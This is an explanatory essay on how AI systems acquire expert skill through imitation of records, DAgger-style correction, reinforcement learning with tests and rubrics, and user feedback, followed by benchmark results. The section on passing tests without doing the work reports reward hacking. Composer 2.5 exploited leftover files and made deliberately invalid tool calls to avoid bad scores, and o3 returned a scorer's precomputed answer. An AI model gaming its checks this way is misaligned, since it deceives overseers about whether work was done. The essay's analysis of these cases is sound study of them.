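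Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the best support workers often ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis. This takes longer at first, but they waste less time fixing the wrong problem. A worker may never have mentioned this habit to anyone, but the questions are in her chats, and a model has to learn when she asks them in order to predict her next message.

The training objective doesn't measure whether an action was good, so a model trained on a whole department's chats learns to reply like its weak workers as well as its strong ones. Developers therefore have to choose whose records to use, or label each record with how well it turned out.

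### Mistakes that lead off the record

Experts' records mostly show the situations that experts get into. Suppose an agent learns to reconcile accounts from an accountant's logs, and early on it matches a payment to the wrong invoice. The accountant almost never does this, so her logs don't show what to do later, when the right invoice has no payment left to match. The agent may match that invoice to another wrong payment, making the books even less like those in the logs. Researchers call this mismatch between the situations in training and those in use "covariate shift".

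Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly such mistakes can compound. Suppose a model departs from the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets, a task takes T steps, and a bad step costs at most 1. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost would be about εT. Ross and Bagnell's bound is

extra cost ≤ εT²

With an error rate of 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, εT is 0.1, but the bound is 10. In the worst case, all the errors fall on the first step, so an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps means a 10% chance of getting that step wrong. If the model gets it wrong and never recovers, it loses all 100 steps, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 steps.

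Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a less extreme example, in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. During training the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the model's own last prediction. The expected number of mistakes is then

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

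With an error rate of 0.001, this gives:

| Steps in the task | Mistakes if errors didn't spread (εT) | Mistakes in the sequence example | Upper bound (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the bound equals the number of steps, so it rules nothing out. But even in the sequence example, a model that seemed 99.9% accurate in training gets more than a quarter of a long sequence wrong.

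This matters little for a system that suggests one reply at a time to a support worker, because she can ignore a bad suggestion and keep the conversation on familiar ground, but it matters much more for an agent that works alone. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent can take up to 80 turns to fix a software bug.

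### Correcting the model's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a first model on the expert's recorded work.
2. Let the model attempt the task, perhaps taking turns with the expert, and record every situation that comes up.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add her answers to the records, train a new model on all of them, and repeat.

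The records then include the bad situations the model gets into and how an expert gets out of them. Ross and colleagues show that if a model has an error rate of ε in the situations it creates, the extra cost is at most uTε. Here u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an accountant can always repair a wrong match at a cost of 3, the bound for 100 steps at an error rate of 0.001 is 0.3, compared with 10 before. (DAgger's own guarantee also includes a constant that doesn't grow with T.) But if a mistake is irreversible, such as paying a fraudster, u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than the old one.

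DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, where the expert was a person, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program.

Chats between experts and AI systems already contain something like step 3. When the accountant complained that her script had reported a late payment as missing, she was responding to a situation the AI system had created. Old messages between accountants contain few corrections of that kind. But in DAgger, the expert responds to every situation, whereas a user corrects only the faults she notices. She may also say what is wrong without showing what she would have done. And the next model may make different mistakes from the ones she corrected.

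Two recent experiments applied the idea to coding agents. Lauffer and colleagues had a weaker model start fixing a bug, then switched to a stronger one at a random point in the first 30 turns. They kept only the attempts that passed the project's tests and trained the weaker model on the stronger model's part. In one attempt, the weaker model spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the stronger model found and fixed it. Agents trained this way fixed 13–14% more bugs than agents trained on attempts the stronger model made from start to finish.

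Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, switched between the two models from turn to turn and recorded what the stronger one would have done each time. They tested the trained models on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs:

| Training | Bugs fixed, model with 4 billion parameters | Bugs fixed, model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
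| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitating the stronger model's own successful attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| DAgger-style correction | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller of the two trained models differed from its teacher in situations it reached on its own. With plain imitation, the difference shrank at first and then grew as training continued, but with DAgger-style correction it stayed low, as the theory predicts.

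In both experiments the "expert" was another model, which could answer at every turn of thousands of attempts, something few accountants would agree to do. So the experiments are good evidence about why copying goes wrong over long tasks, but not about how much skill a developer could get from human experts this way.

### When longer tasks need not be harder

The εT² bound describes the worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a much better one for models trained with the usual logarithmic penalty. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then

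extra cost ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

R is the most that can be at stake in a whole task, N is the number of candidate models the developer is choosing among, and n is the number of recorded tasks. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and the number of steps doesn't appear in it.

For example, suppose that each task simply succeeds or fails, so R is 1, and that the developer is choosing among a million candidate models. With 14,000 recorded tasks, the developer can be 95% confident that the model fails at most one percentage point more often than the expert. This is true whether a task takes ten steps or a thousand. (A real language model has vastly more than a million possible settings, so nobody should use this formula to work out how many chats a company needs.)

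The proof relies on the model and a consistent expert being in the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree during a task is the same on the expert's path as on the model's own. Training on whole records reduces that chance. This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell's bound, which uses only the average error rate per step.

The result assumes that the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and can behave exactly as the expert does. If the expert's choices vary, the developer needs more records. In tasks where every step counts, the number needed can again grow with the square of the number of steps. An expert may also look inconsistent only because the record is incomplete, like the support worker who answered identical complaints differently because of a flag that wasn't in the chat.

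*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) studies what happens when no available model can fully match the expert. Next-token prediction can then produce a model that is worse than the best one available, by a factor that grows with the length of the sequence. Rohatgi and Block show how to keep this factor roughly proportional to the length, but prove that no training objective of this kind can do better. Whether errors multiply when a model copies accountants or lawyers therefore depends on how closely the model can match them, which has to be measured.

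### An assistant trained on support workers' chats

The customer support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues is a test of this kind in a real workplace, a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Their November 2024 revision covers 5,172 support workers and 3 million chats, and its figures differ slightly from those in the 2023 version. Most of the workers were in the Philippines. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and workers spent much of that time finding out what was wrong.

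A second company built the assistant by further training a GPT model on past support chats. The training data included outcomes, such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took, and marked which workers the employer considered top performers. The company also trained the model to favour replies that showed empathy and gave customers the right documentation. The assistant followed each live chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. It made no suggestion when it had too little training data for the situation. Workers could edit or ignore its suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

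The company introduced the assistant mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Workers first had to attend a three-hour session, only two people could run these sessions, and the budget limited the number of licences. Members of the same team therefore got access at different times. On average, about 5% of a team had it in October 2020 and about 70% in January 2021.

This let the researchers compare the change in a worker's output after she got access with the change among colleagues who didn't have it yet. They adjusted for lasting differences between workers, time in the job, and busy periods such as tax season. Managers decided who went first, so the rollout wasn't randomised. To check for favouritism, the researchers used the date when a worker's team first got access instead of her own date, and found an even larger gain. The company had also run a small randomised pilot. The researchers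 could identify only the 22 workers who received the assistant, but those workers improved about as much as workers in the main study.

With the assistant, workers solved an average of 15% more problems per hour, about 2.3 instead of 2.0. The share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction hardly changed. Less skilled and less experienced workers solved about 30% more problems per hour, and the least skilled fifth solved 36% more. New workers who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 problems per hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months.

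The most skilled fifth of workers solved no more problems per hour with the assistant, and their success rate and customers' satisfaction fell slightly. Perhaps the suggestions distracted them, or they accepted an adequate suggestion when they could have written something better. Since the assistant learns from the best workers' chats, this decline might make later versions worse, although the researchers found no sign of that during the study.

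### Did the skill come from the best workers?

The study gives good evidence that the assistant made newer workers more productive, but those gains alone can't show that it passed on the best workers' practices. So the researchers also looked at what happened when the assistant failed and how workers wrote.

The best evidence that workers learned something lasting comes from software failures, when the assistant stopped making suggestions for a few minutes or hours. If workers had only been copying it, they should have returned to their old speed. After one month with the assistant, they handled chats during a failure hardly any faster than before they had it, but after three months they were faster. Workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning improved quickly. Those who often ignored them did not improve, even after months of access, so ordinary practice probably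 doesn't explain the whole difference.

This test has several weaknesses. The researchers knew how long each chat lasted but not whether the worker solved the problem, and a worker can finish quickly by giving up. People who followed the suggestions may have been more eager to learn in general. The estimates are also noisy, and chats seem to have shortened more when the assistant failed (15–25%) than when it was working (10–15%). The researchers suggest that customers may have had different kinds of problems at those times.

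The researchers also tested whether the workers' language converged, using software that scores how similar two texts are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same meaning. Chats by high-skilled and low-skilled workers scored 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. For comparison, chats by the same worker in different months scored 0.67. The low-skilled workers' language changed more than the high-skilled workers' did.

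That would happen if weaker workers picked up their better colleagues' way of handling customers, or if everyone pasted text from the same assistant, whatever it had learned from. It would be more informative to compare the weaker workers' new messages with what the best workers wrote before they had the assistant. The researchers call this analysis "only suggestive", partly because customers may have started asking about different things.

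Some of the assistant's benefit probably had little to do with learning from the best workers. The assistant improved workers' English, especially in the Philippines, and a GPT model can write fluent English without training on support chats. The links to technical documents may also have helped, since a worker who has never met a problem may not know that a document about it exists. Time savings were largest for moderately rare problems, at about 14%, compared with 10% for the most common ones.

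Studies in other fields also weaken the pattern of gains as evidence of transfer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite experiments with law students, consultants, professional writers and programmers in which the weaker performers again gained most. Participants used general tools such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, not tools trained specifically on the best performers in their group.

To find out what the best workers' chats contributed, the company would have needed to give some workers an assistant trained without those chats. The tutoring study included a similar comparison, though for a much simpler task.

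### Decision steps inferred from tutors' replies

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, asked whether a model could infer how expert tutors think from what they write. They used an existing collection of 700 real online exchanges between tutors and primary school pupils. Each exchange ends with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. The researchers who collected the exchanges had also asked expert maths teachers how they would have replied. In one exchange, a pupil says that Mike has 10 cookies left after eating 3 of his 4. The novice only praises the attempt and awards a point, while the expert suggests drawing 4 cookies and erasing the 3 that Mike eats.

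Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o 320 of these exchanges, with both replies, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It produced a list of steps, such as:

- identify the mistake
- acknowledge the pupil's effort
- clarify the concept
- ask probing questions
- encourage another attempt

For comparison, the earlier researchers had used cognitive task analysis to interview four expert tutors, and had turned the interviews into three steps in which a tutor infers the type of error, chooses a strategy from a list, and identifies the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues also had GPT-4o write one set of steps without seeing any exchanges, and another set with the exchanges but a limit of three steps.

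In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each set of steps to reply to 122 new mistakes, then scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. In the second, people who had never tutored maths read one set of steps, or none, and each replied to five mistakes. Each group had 85 to 99 people. GPT-4o scored their replies for usefulness and caring, and the researchers measured how far these replies fell short of the experts' replies to the same mistakes.

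| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: points gained over no guidance | Beginners' replies: points below the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Steps from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, no exchanges | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from exchanges, limited to three | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from exchanges, any number | 0.72 | −0.09 |

When GPT-4o wrote the replies, the steps it had inferred freely from the exchanges beat the interview steps by 0.246 points and the steps it had written without any exchanges by 0.284 points. The second difference suggests that the exchanges contributed something. With beginners, the freely inferred steps cut the gap to the experts by 0.517 points more than the interview steps did, leaving no measurable gap.

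### Caring, usefulness and the scores

Most of that advantage was in caring. In the first experiment, the inferred steps scored 0.448 points higher than the interview steps for caring. They also scored 0.170 points higher for usefulness, but that difference could have been chance. With beginners, the caring gap was 0.818 points smaller than with the interview steps, and usefulness did not differ reliably.

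GPT-4o may have done better mainly by detecting how regularly the experts encouraged pupils and turning this into an instruction that beginners could follow. Its second step is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and its last is to end with encouragement. About 60% of the beginners who read these steps began their replies with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The interview steps mention encouraging and motivating the pupil only as items in long lists of options. Still, the experts had mentioned encouragement, and it is something people can put into words, so Cho and colleagues' view that their results support Polanyi's paradox seems too strong.

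The format of the steps also matters. When the researchers limited GPT-4o to three steps, like those from the interviews, its steps no longer had a statistically significant advantage over the interview steps in either experiment.

GPT-4o's overall scores were not significantly different when it used general tutoring tips from two university web pages instead of the inferred steps. The inferred steps scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher than the two sets of tips for usefulness, but one set of tips scored higher for caring. The usefulness result is better evidence of expertise in teaching maths, although GPT-4o may already have learned some of that expertise in its original training.

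Cho and colleagues also varied the number of exchanges. With only one to three, GPT-4o's replies were inconsistent and scored near or below the experts' replies. With enough exchanges, they consistently scored higher than the experts', and then the scores levelled off. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o was learning how experts decide rather than just copying their style. But a model might also need several examples to pick up a style, so this result doesn't show which explanation is correct.

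Since a language model, GPT-4o, gave all the scores, the researchers asked eight people with tutoring experience to rate 40 of the replies. Their ranking broadly agreed with GPT-4o's, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order. Agreement was higher for caring (0.79) than for usefulness (0.54), so the scores are less reliable for usefulness, which matters most for a pupil's learning. No pupil read the new replies, so the study can't show whether any of them helped someone understand arithmetic.

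The comparison with experts is also less impressive than it sounds, and a few minutes with a list of steps is unlikely to have made anyone an expert tutor. The teachers wrote their replies for a research project, with no pupil waiting for an answer and no chance to follow up. Beginners with no guidance scored within one point of them on a ten-point scale, so either the task needs little expertise or the scores don't measure much of it.

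The task is also narrow. A reply to a mistake in 6 × 9 + 2 depends on four short messages and some primary school maths. A lawyer's advice might depend on hundreds of pages of documents, and a doctor's on an examination that never appears in the chat. Cho and colleagues say the method still needs testing in fields such as sales and negotiation, where experts' behaviour may be harder to observe.

The researchers repeated the first experiment with other models. The results were broadly the same when a model from xAI scored the replies. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, did worse with its own inferred steps than with the interview steps. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 carried out every stage, the steps they inferred from the exchanges again worked better than the interview steps. But with these newer models, steps written without any exchanges worked about as well as the inferred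 steps, and the difference was not significant.

If that result holds up, newer models can reproduce this piece of expertise without learning it from these tutors. They may already have learned enough about encouraging children and explaining arithmetic from the rest of their training. The software company's support chats probably contained more that was new to a general model, because they covered faults and fixes in the company's own products, which are described in few other places.

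## Learning by practice and from expert graders

A model can learn from records only if somebody has already done the work. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the work itself and learns from a score, so it can find methods that no log contains. But somebody still has to decide what earns a good score. For some tasks, a computer can check the result. For the rest, developers pay experts to describe good work.

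### Practising on the accountant's script

The accountant's script failed when the clerk sent the two parts of a payment on different days. Fixing the script would be a small but realistic training task. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) describes what such a task needs: a written statement of the problem, a working copy of the code where the model can run commands, and tests. One test would check that the two parts match the single entry in the books. Others would check that the change hasn't broken anything, for example that the script still doesn't combine payments to different suppliers.

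Suppose the model attempts the task eight times, always from the same starting code. In six attempts it changes the line that compares dates and stops, and a test fails because another part of the script also assumes a single date. In the other two it searches the code first, finds both places and passes every test. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.25. The training software then works out how much better or worse than average each attempt was:

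advantage = score − average score of the group

This gives +0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. The software adjusts the parameters to increase

the sum of advantage × ln π(a | s) over all steps of all attempts

This update uses the model's own actions, whereas imitation learning applies the same logarithm to an expert's actions and weights them all equally. The update makes the steps in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable, so next time the model is slightly more likely to search before it edits.

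Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training of this kind for a model in the company's code editor. The score in that training also depends on whether the code is concise and follows good engineering practice. A slide from a Cursor talk, reproduced by the conference organiser AI Engineer, shows two attempts much like those above, with a tick for the one that searches the codebase before editing and a cross for the one that doesn't.

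If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. Tasks therefore have to be ones the model solves only some of the time. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that the newer model began to solve most of its training problems, so the company kept selecting and creating harder ones. In one method, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it and pass the program's existing tests. This produces practice tasks with little effort, but the tests still reflect the judgement of whoever wrote them. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using test results as the main reward for fixing bugs whenever a project has tests.

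A single score also gives little information about which steps helped when an attempt has hundreds of them. Training reinforces a pointless step in a successful attempt as much as the step that solved the problem, and distinguishing them takes many more attempts. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added hints at particular steps. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, the training software inserted a list of the available tools, measured how this changed the model's probabilities, and trained the model towards the new probabilities without the list.

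Some researchers argue that this kind of training mostly makes a model choose solutions it could already find, rather than extending what it can do. Cursor tested this by measuring both the average success rate and how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. Both rose during training, which Cursor takes as a sign that the model was reaching more correct solutions. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the second measure also rises when a model gets more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, at least one attempt in ten succeeds about 18% of the time. If it solves the problem in 20% of attempts, that figure is 89%. The distinction may not matter much to an employer, who couldn't rely on a method that works once in fifty attempts.

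### How far this resembles human practice

The model improves by trial and error, like Autor's child on the bicycle, and what it learns may be just as hard to put into words. Practice can therefore produce something like tacit knowledge even when the model has no human expert to copy.

People learn much more from each attempt than agents do, though. An accountant who sees the script fail once can work out why and remember it for years. An agent can also read an error message and reason about it during an attempt, but in the basic method only the score affects its parameters. A pianist repeats a difficult bar until it is right, whereas Composer 2 never trained on the same problem twice. People can also decide what to practise, or ask a colleague what they're doing wrong.

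The model also practises without doing the rest of the job. The accountant insists on one entry per invoice because she has to deal with the auditors. If no test requires this, a model can practise on her script indefinitely and never learn it. Ryle's map-reading recruit learned to judge his own work. A model trained against tests learns to meet their standard, but it may not learn to recognise a bad test.

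### When no test exists

Nobody can run a legal memo to see whether it works. Developers instead pay lawyers to write tasks, sometimes with model answers, and to list what a good answer should contain. This list is called a rubric. Suppose a client has a three-year contract with a cleaning company that keeps missing visits, and she wants to know whether she can leave early. A short rubric might be:

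| What the memo should do | Points |
|---|---|
| Identify the clause that lets her end the contract for a "material breach" | 4 |
| Point out that she must first give the cleaners 30 days to put things right | 4 |
| Cite only real cases, and describe them correctly | 4 |
| Explain whether the missed visits are serious enough to be a material breach | 5 |
| Give advice that is suitably cautious but that she can act on | 3 |

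Another language model often does the grading. A memo that meets every criterion except discussing how serious the missed visits are gets 15 points out of 20, or a reward of 0.75, and training then proceeds as it does with software. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an ordinary test is a rubric with one criterion.

A grader with the contract and a law library can check the clause, the 30 days and the cases, but can't look up what counts as "serious enough" or "suitably cautious". The lawyer may recognise an over-cautious memo immediately without being able to say where the line is, and the grader has to apply her words without her. The table also shows none of the judgement she used in choosing the points. She may have left something out, such as whether the client would prefer to keep the cleaners and pay less. Like the experts who checked XCON, she might only think of this when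 she sees a memo that earns full marks but would still be bad advice.

Even so, experts have to explain less for a rubric than they did for an expert system. XCON's experts had to explain how to produce a correct answer. The lawyer only has to explain how to recognise one, and the model finds its own way of producing it. Much of what she couldn't explain about writing memos may therefore not matter, but the rubric will still leave out anything she can't explain about judging them.

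*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a project in which training on criteria written by experts improved models of very different sizes, and the improvement carried over to agent tasks they hadn't trained on. It also describes a project in which mixing rubrics with checkable answers worked better than using either alone. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, use experts' criteria to train agents, which gives the agents more to learn from than a pass or a fail. A separate test is needed to find out whether experienced lawyers would prefer the resulting memos, because a rubric score doesn't reflect faults that the rubric leaves out.

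### Buying expert work

Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That is roughly 17,000 hours of work a day from one supplier. These self-reported figures are now more than a year old and cover many kinds of work, but they give an idea of the cost. At $85 an hour, if a lawyer took three hours to write a task and its rubric, a thousand tasks with rubrics would cost about $255,000, before the recruiter's fee.

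Some developers want the work that experts have already done. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real assignments from current or past jobs, including the request they received and the file they delivered. OpenAI wanted to compare its agents with human professionals. It told contractors to remove confidential material first, which leaves each contractor to decide what a former employer would consider confidential. Real files show what was good enough for an actual manager, which an expert inventing a task might get wrong. But like the accountant's chat, a finished file doesn't record the options its author rejected.

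Experts can also use what they know to build the environment where a model practises. Reboot gives the example of Mechanize, a company founded in 2025 to automate software engineering, which builds simulated workplaces for models. The same essay describes an engineer whose program for tracking new flats for rent returns nothing, not even an error message, because the website has blocked it for making too many requests. A developer who has seen this happen could build an imitation website that also blocks visitors silently, and a model could practise on it until it learned to space out its requests. The model would then learn from the developer's experience without anyone writing down what to do.

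### Learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

Users of a product also grade a model's work whenever they accept or reject it, and they do it for nothing. Cursor's editor includes Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer presses a key to accept it or carries on typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turned more than 400 million requests a day into training. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

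0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model does best by staying silent when the chance of acceptance is lower, and nobody has to explain why a suggestion was annoying.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. So Tab seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion, which is part of working with someone but isn't the same as writing better code.

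Cursor later did something similar with Composer, its agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so they train on real users' reactions. In about five hours, the company can collect billions of tokens of interactions with one version, turn them into rewards, update the model, check for regressions and release the next version. In a comparison of versions running at the same time, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster.

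These gains are modest, and they reflect what users tolerated as well as what was correct. The accountant who matched a payment by hand without complaining would have counted as satisfied. If beginners accept code that an expert would reject, the training rewards that code too. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would come closer to recovering a group's expertise. For example, if a firm's programmers kept rejecting code that broke an unwritten rule, the model could learn the rule from the rejections.

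### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that a model can reach expert results without recovering what particular experts know. Proofs are unusually easy to check because mathematicians and models can write them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of them. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) says that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with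 academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced proofs that the Kakeya conjecture in geometry is true and that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science, is false.

Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

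Since these problems were open, no chat history contained a finished solution for a model to copy, but the models did have other help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays one number theorist's view that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and notes that Alpöge guided Claude for months. The October results are therefore better evidence that a model can work without an expert's guidance. Even those results relied on generations of published mathematics, and the dispute over Buckmaster's drafts shows how hard it is to rule out some help from chats. Overall, there is evidence against the need for particular people's unpublished working knowledge, but little evidence on whether a model could do without published knowledge.

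Skill learned by practice may also not carry over to other work. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. No tool checks wedding plans or legal advice the way Lean checks mathematical proofs.

### The medallists' reply

In September, before most of these results, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. Their declaration, which Terence Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), accepts that AI can solve major problems but calls solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had found new ideas, which other mathematicians would then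 discuss and simplify until they could go into a textbook. The medallists fear that if solutions arrive faster than mathematicians can do this, mathematics could accumulate true statements that nobody understands.

The Riemann proof fits the description well. Alpöge tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical prose and called the resulting 250,000 pages an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human can reasonably claim to understand the proof. The association also says that no mathematician can be fully certain the proof is correct, but this is much less persuasive because many separate programs have checked it.

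In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies to the medallists that mathematicians have always used theorems they don't fully understand, so machine-made ones give them more to work with. Also replying, Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the point, but says that universities spent decades rewarding output and can hardly blame machines for producing it. He also asks why anyone should assume that AI will be good at proving theorems but bad at explaining them.

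There is already a little evidence on that last point. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems and ready two days after the proof's release. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. OpenAI has also moved some way towards the medallists' position, describing its October manuscripts as "raw research data" and asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

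How much the objection matters depends on what people want from the work. A client who needs her accounts reconciled may not care whether anyone learned something from doing it. In mathematics, understanding is a large part of what people want, and a Lean checker doesn't measure it.

### Passing the test without doing the work

A proxy causes a more direct problem when a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In some of its practice tasks, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild features that an agent had deleted. In two of them, it used skillful workarounds instead of the skill Cursor wanted to train. In one, it found a leftover file that a code-checking tool had saved, worked out the file's format and recovered part of the deleted code's definition. In the other, it reconstructed a piece of outside software by decompiling the finished program.

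Training on users didn't prevent this either. Cursor originally threw out examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. This could look like a good professional's caution. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was editing less and less.

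In June 2025 METR reported that a finished model, OpenAI's o3, had gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, or about 30%. In one task, which asked for a faster program, o3 found the answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned that instead. On a broader set of tasks, mostly in software, METR caught it doing this in 8 of 1,087 attempts. The model could see the scoring code in the research tasks, which probably explains much of the difference. Newer models may behave better or be harder to catch, so 30% may not be the current rate.

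A rubric is easier to game in some ways, because its grader has to interpret words. A model could learn to add, regardless of the facts, a paragraph weighing the missed visits from both sides and a sentence advising the client to "proceed carefully". A grading model might give both full marks. The lawyer who wrote the rubric would probably see that the memo avoids the client's question, but she might find it hard to say which points to take off using her own list.

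## How well AI does professional work, and what users' expertise adds

A model can game its training scores, so they are a poor guide to how well it does professional work. Several organisations have instead given agents realistic jobs and had people compare their output with a professional's work or an employer's standard. Depending on the test, the agents' performance ranged from nearly matching professionals to failing completely.

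### Three tests

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, which take a professional about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must look up the relevant World Health Organization standards, then prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. Other experts compare the AI's file with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score that February, with wins or ties in 74% of comparisons. In April, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

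A win means an expert preferred the AI's file to one professional's file. A mediocre file can win if the professional did a poor job, and a losing file might still have been usable. A serious error in a quote also counts no more than clumsy formatting if either one loses the comparison. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, pointed out in February that models had reached parity with experts on GDPval while AI's economic effects remained muted, though slow adoption could also explain the muted effects.

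Models may also have got better at GDPval's published tasks than at similar work they haven't seen. Mercor extended the test with private tasks. Grok 4.6 scores 86.0% on the original tasks and 61.8% on Mercor's, while Claude Fable 5 scores 78.6% and 65.3%. Of the top five models on Mercor's list, Fable 5 does worst on the original tasks and best on the new ones. Harder tasks would lower every score but wouldn't normally reverse the order, so some models have probably adapted to the public set. The scores are close, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Mercor also sells data of this kind, so it benefits if developers think the public tests are no longer useful.

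For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past projects from freelancers, mostly on the platform Upwork, and selected 240 to test AI agents. Most had been done for clients. One project asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds, based on photographs, and five animations of their features. The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours per project, but half the projects took less than 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work and whether it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did.

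When the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (about 38 of 240 projects) for Fable 5. Scale AI's public RLI leaderboard lists nothing newer than Fable 5.

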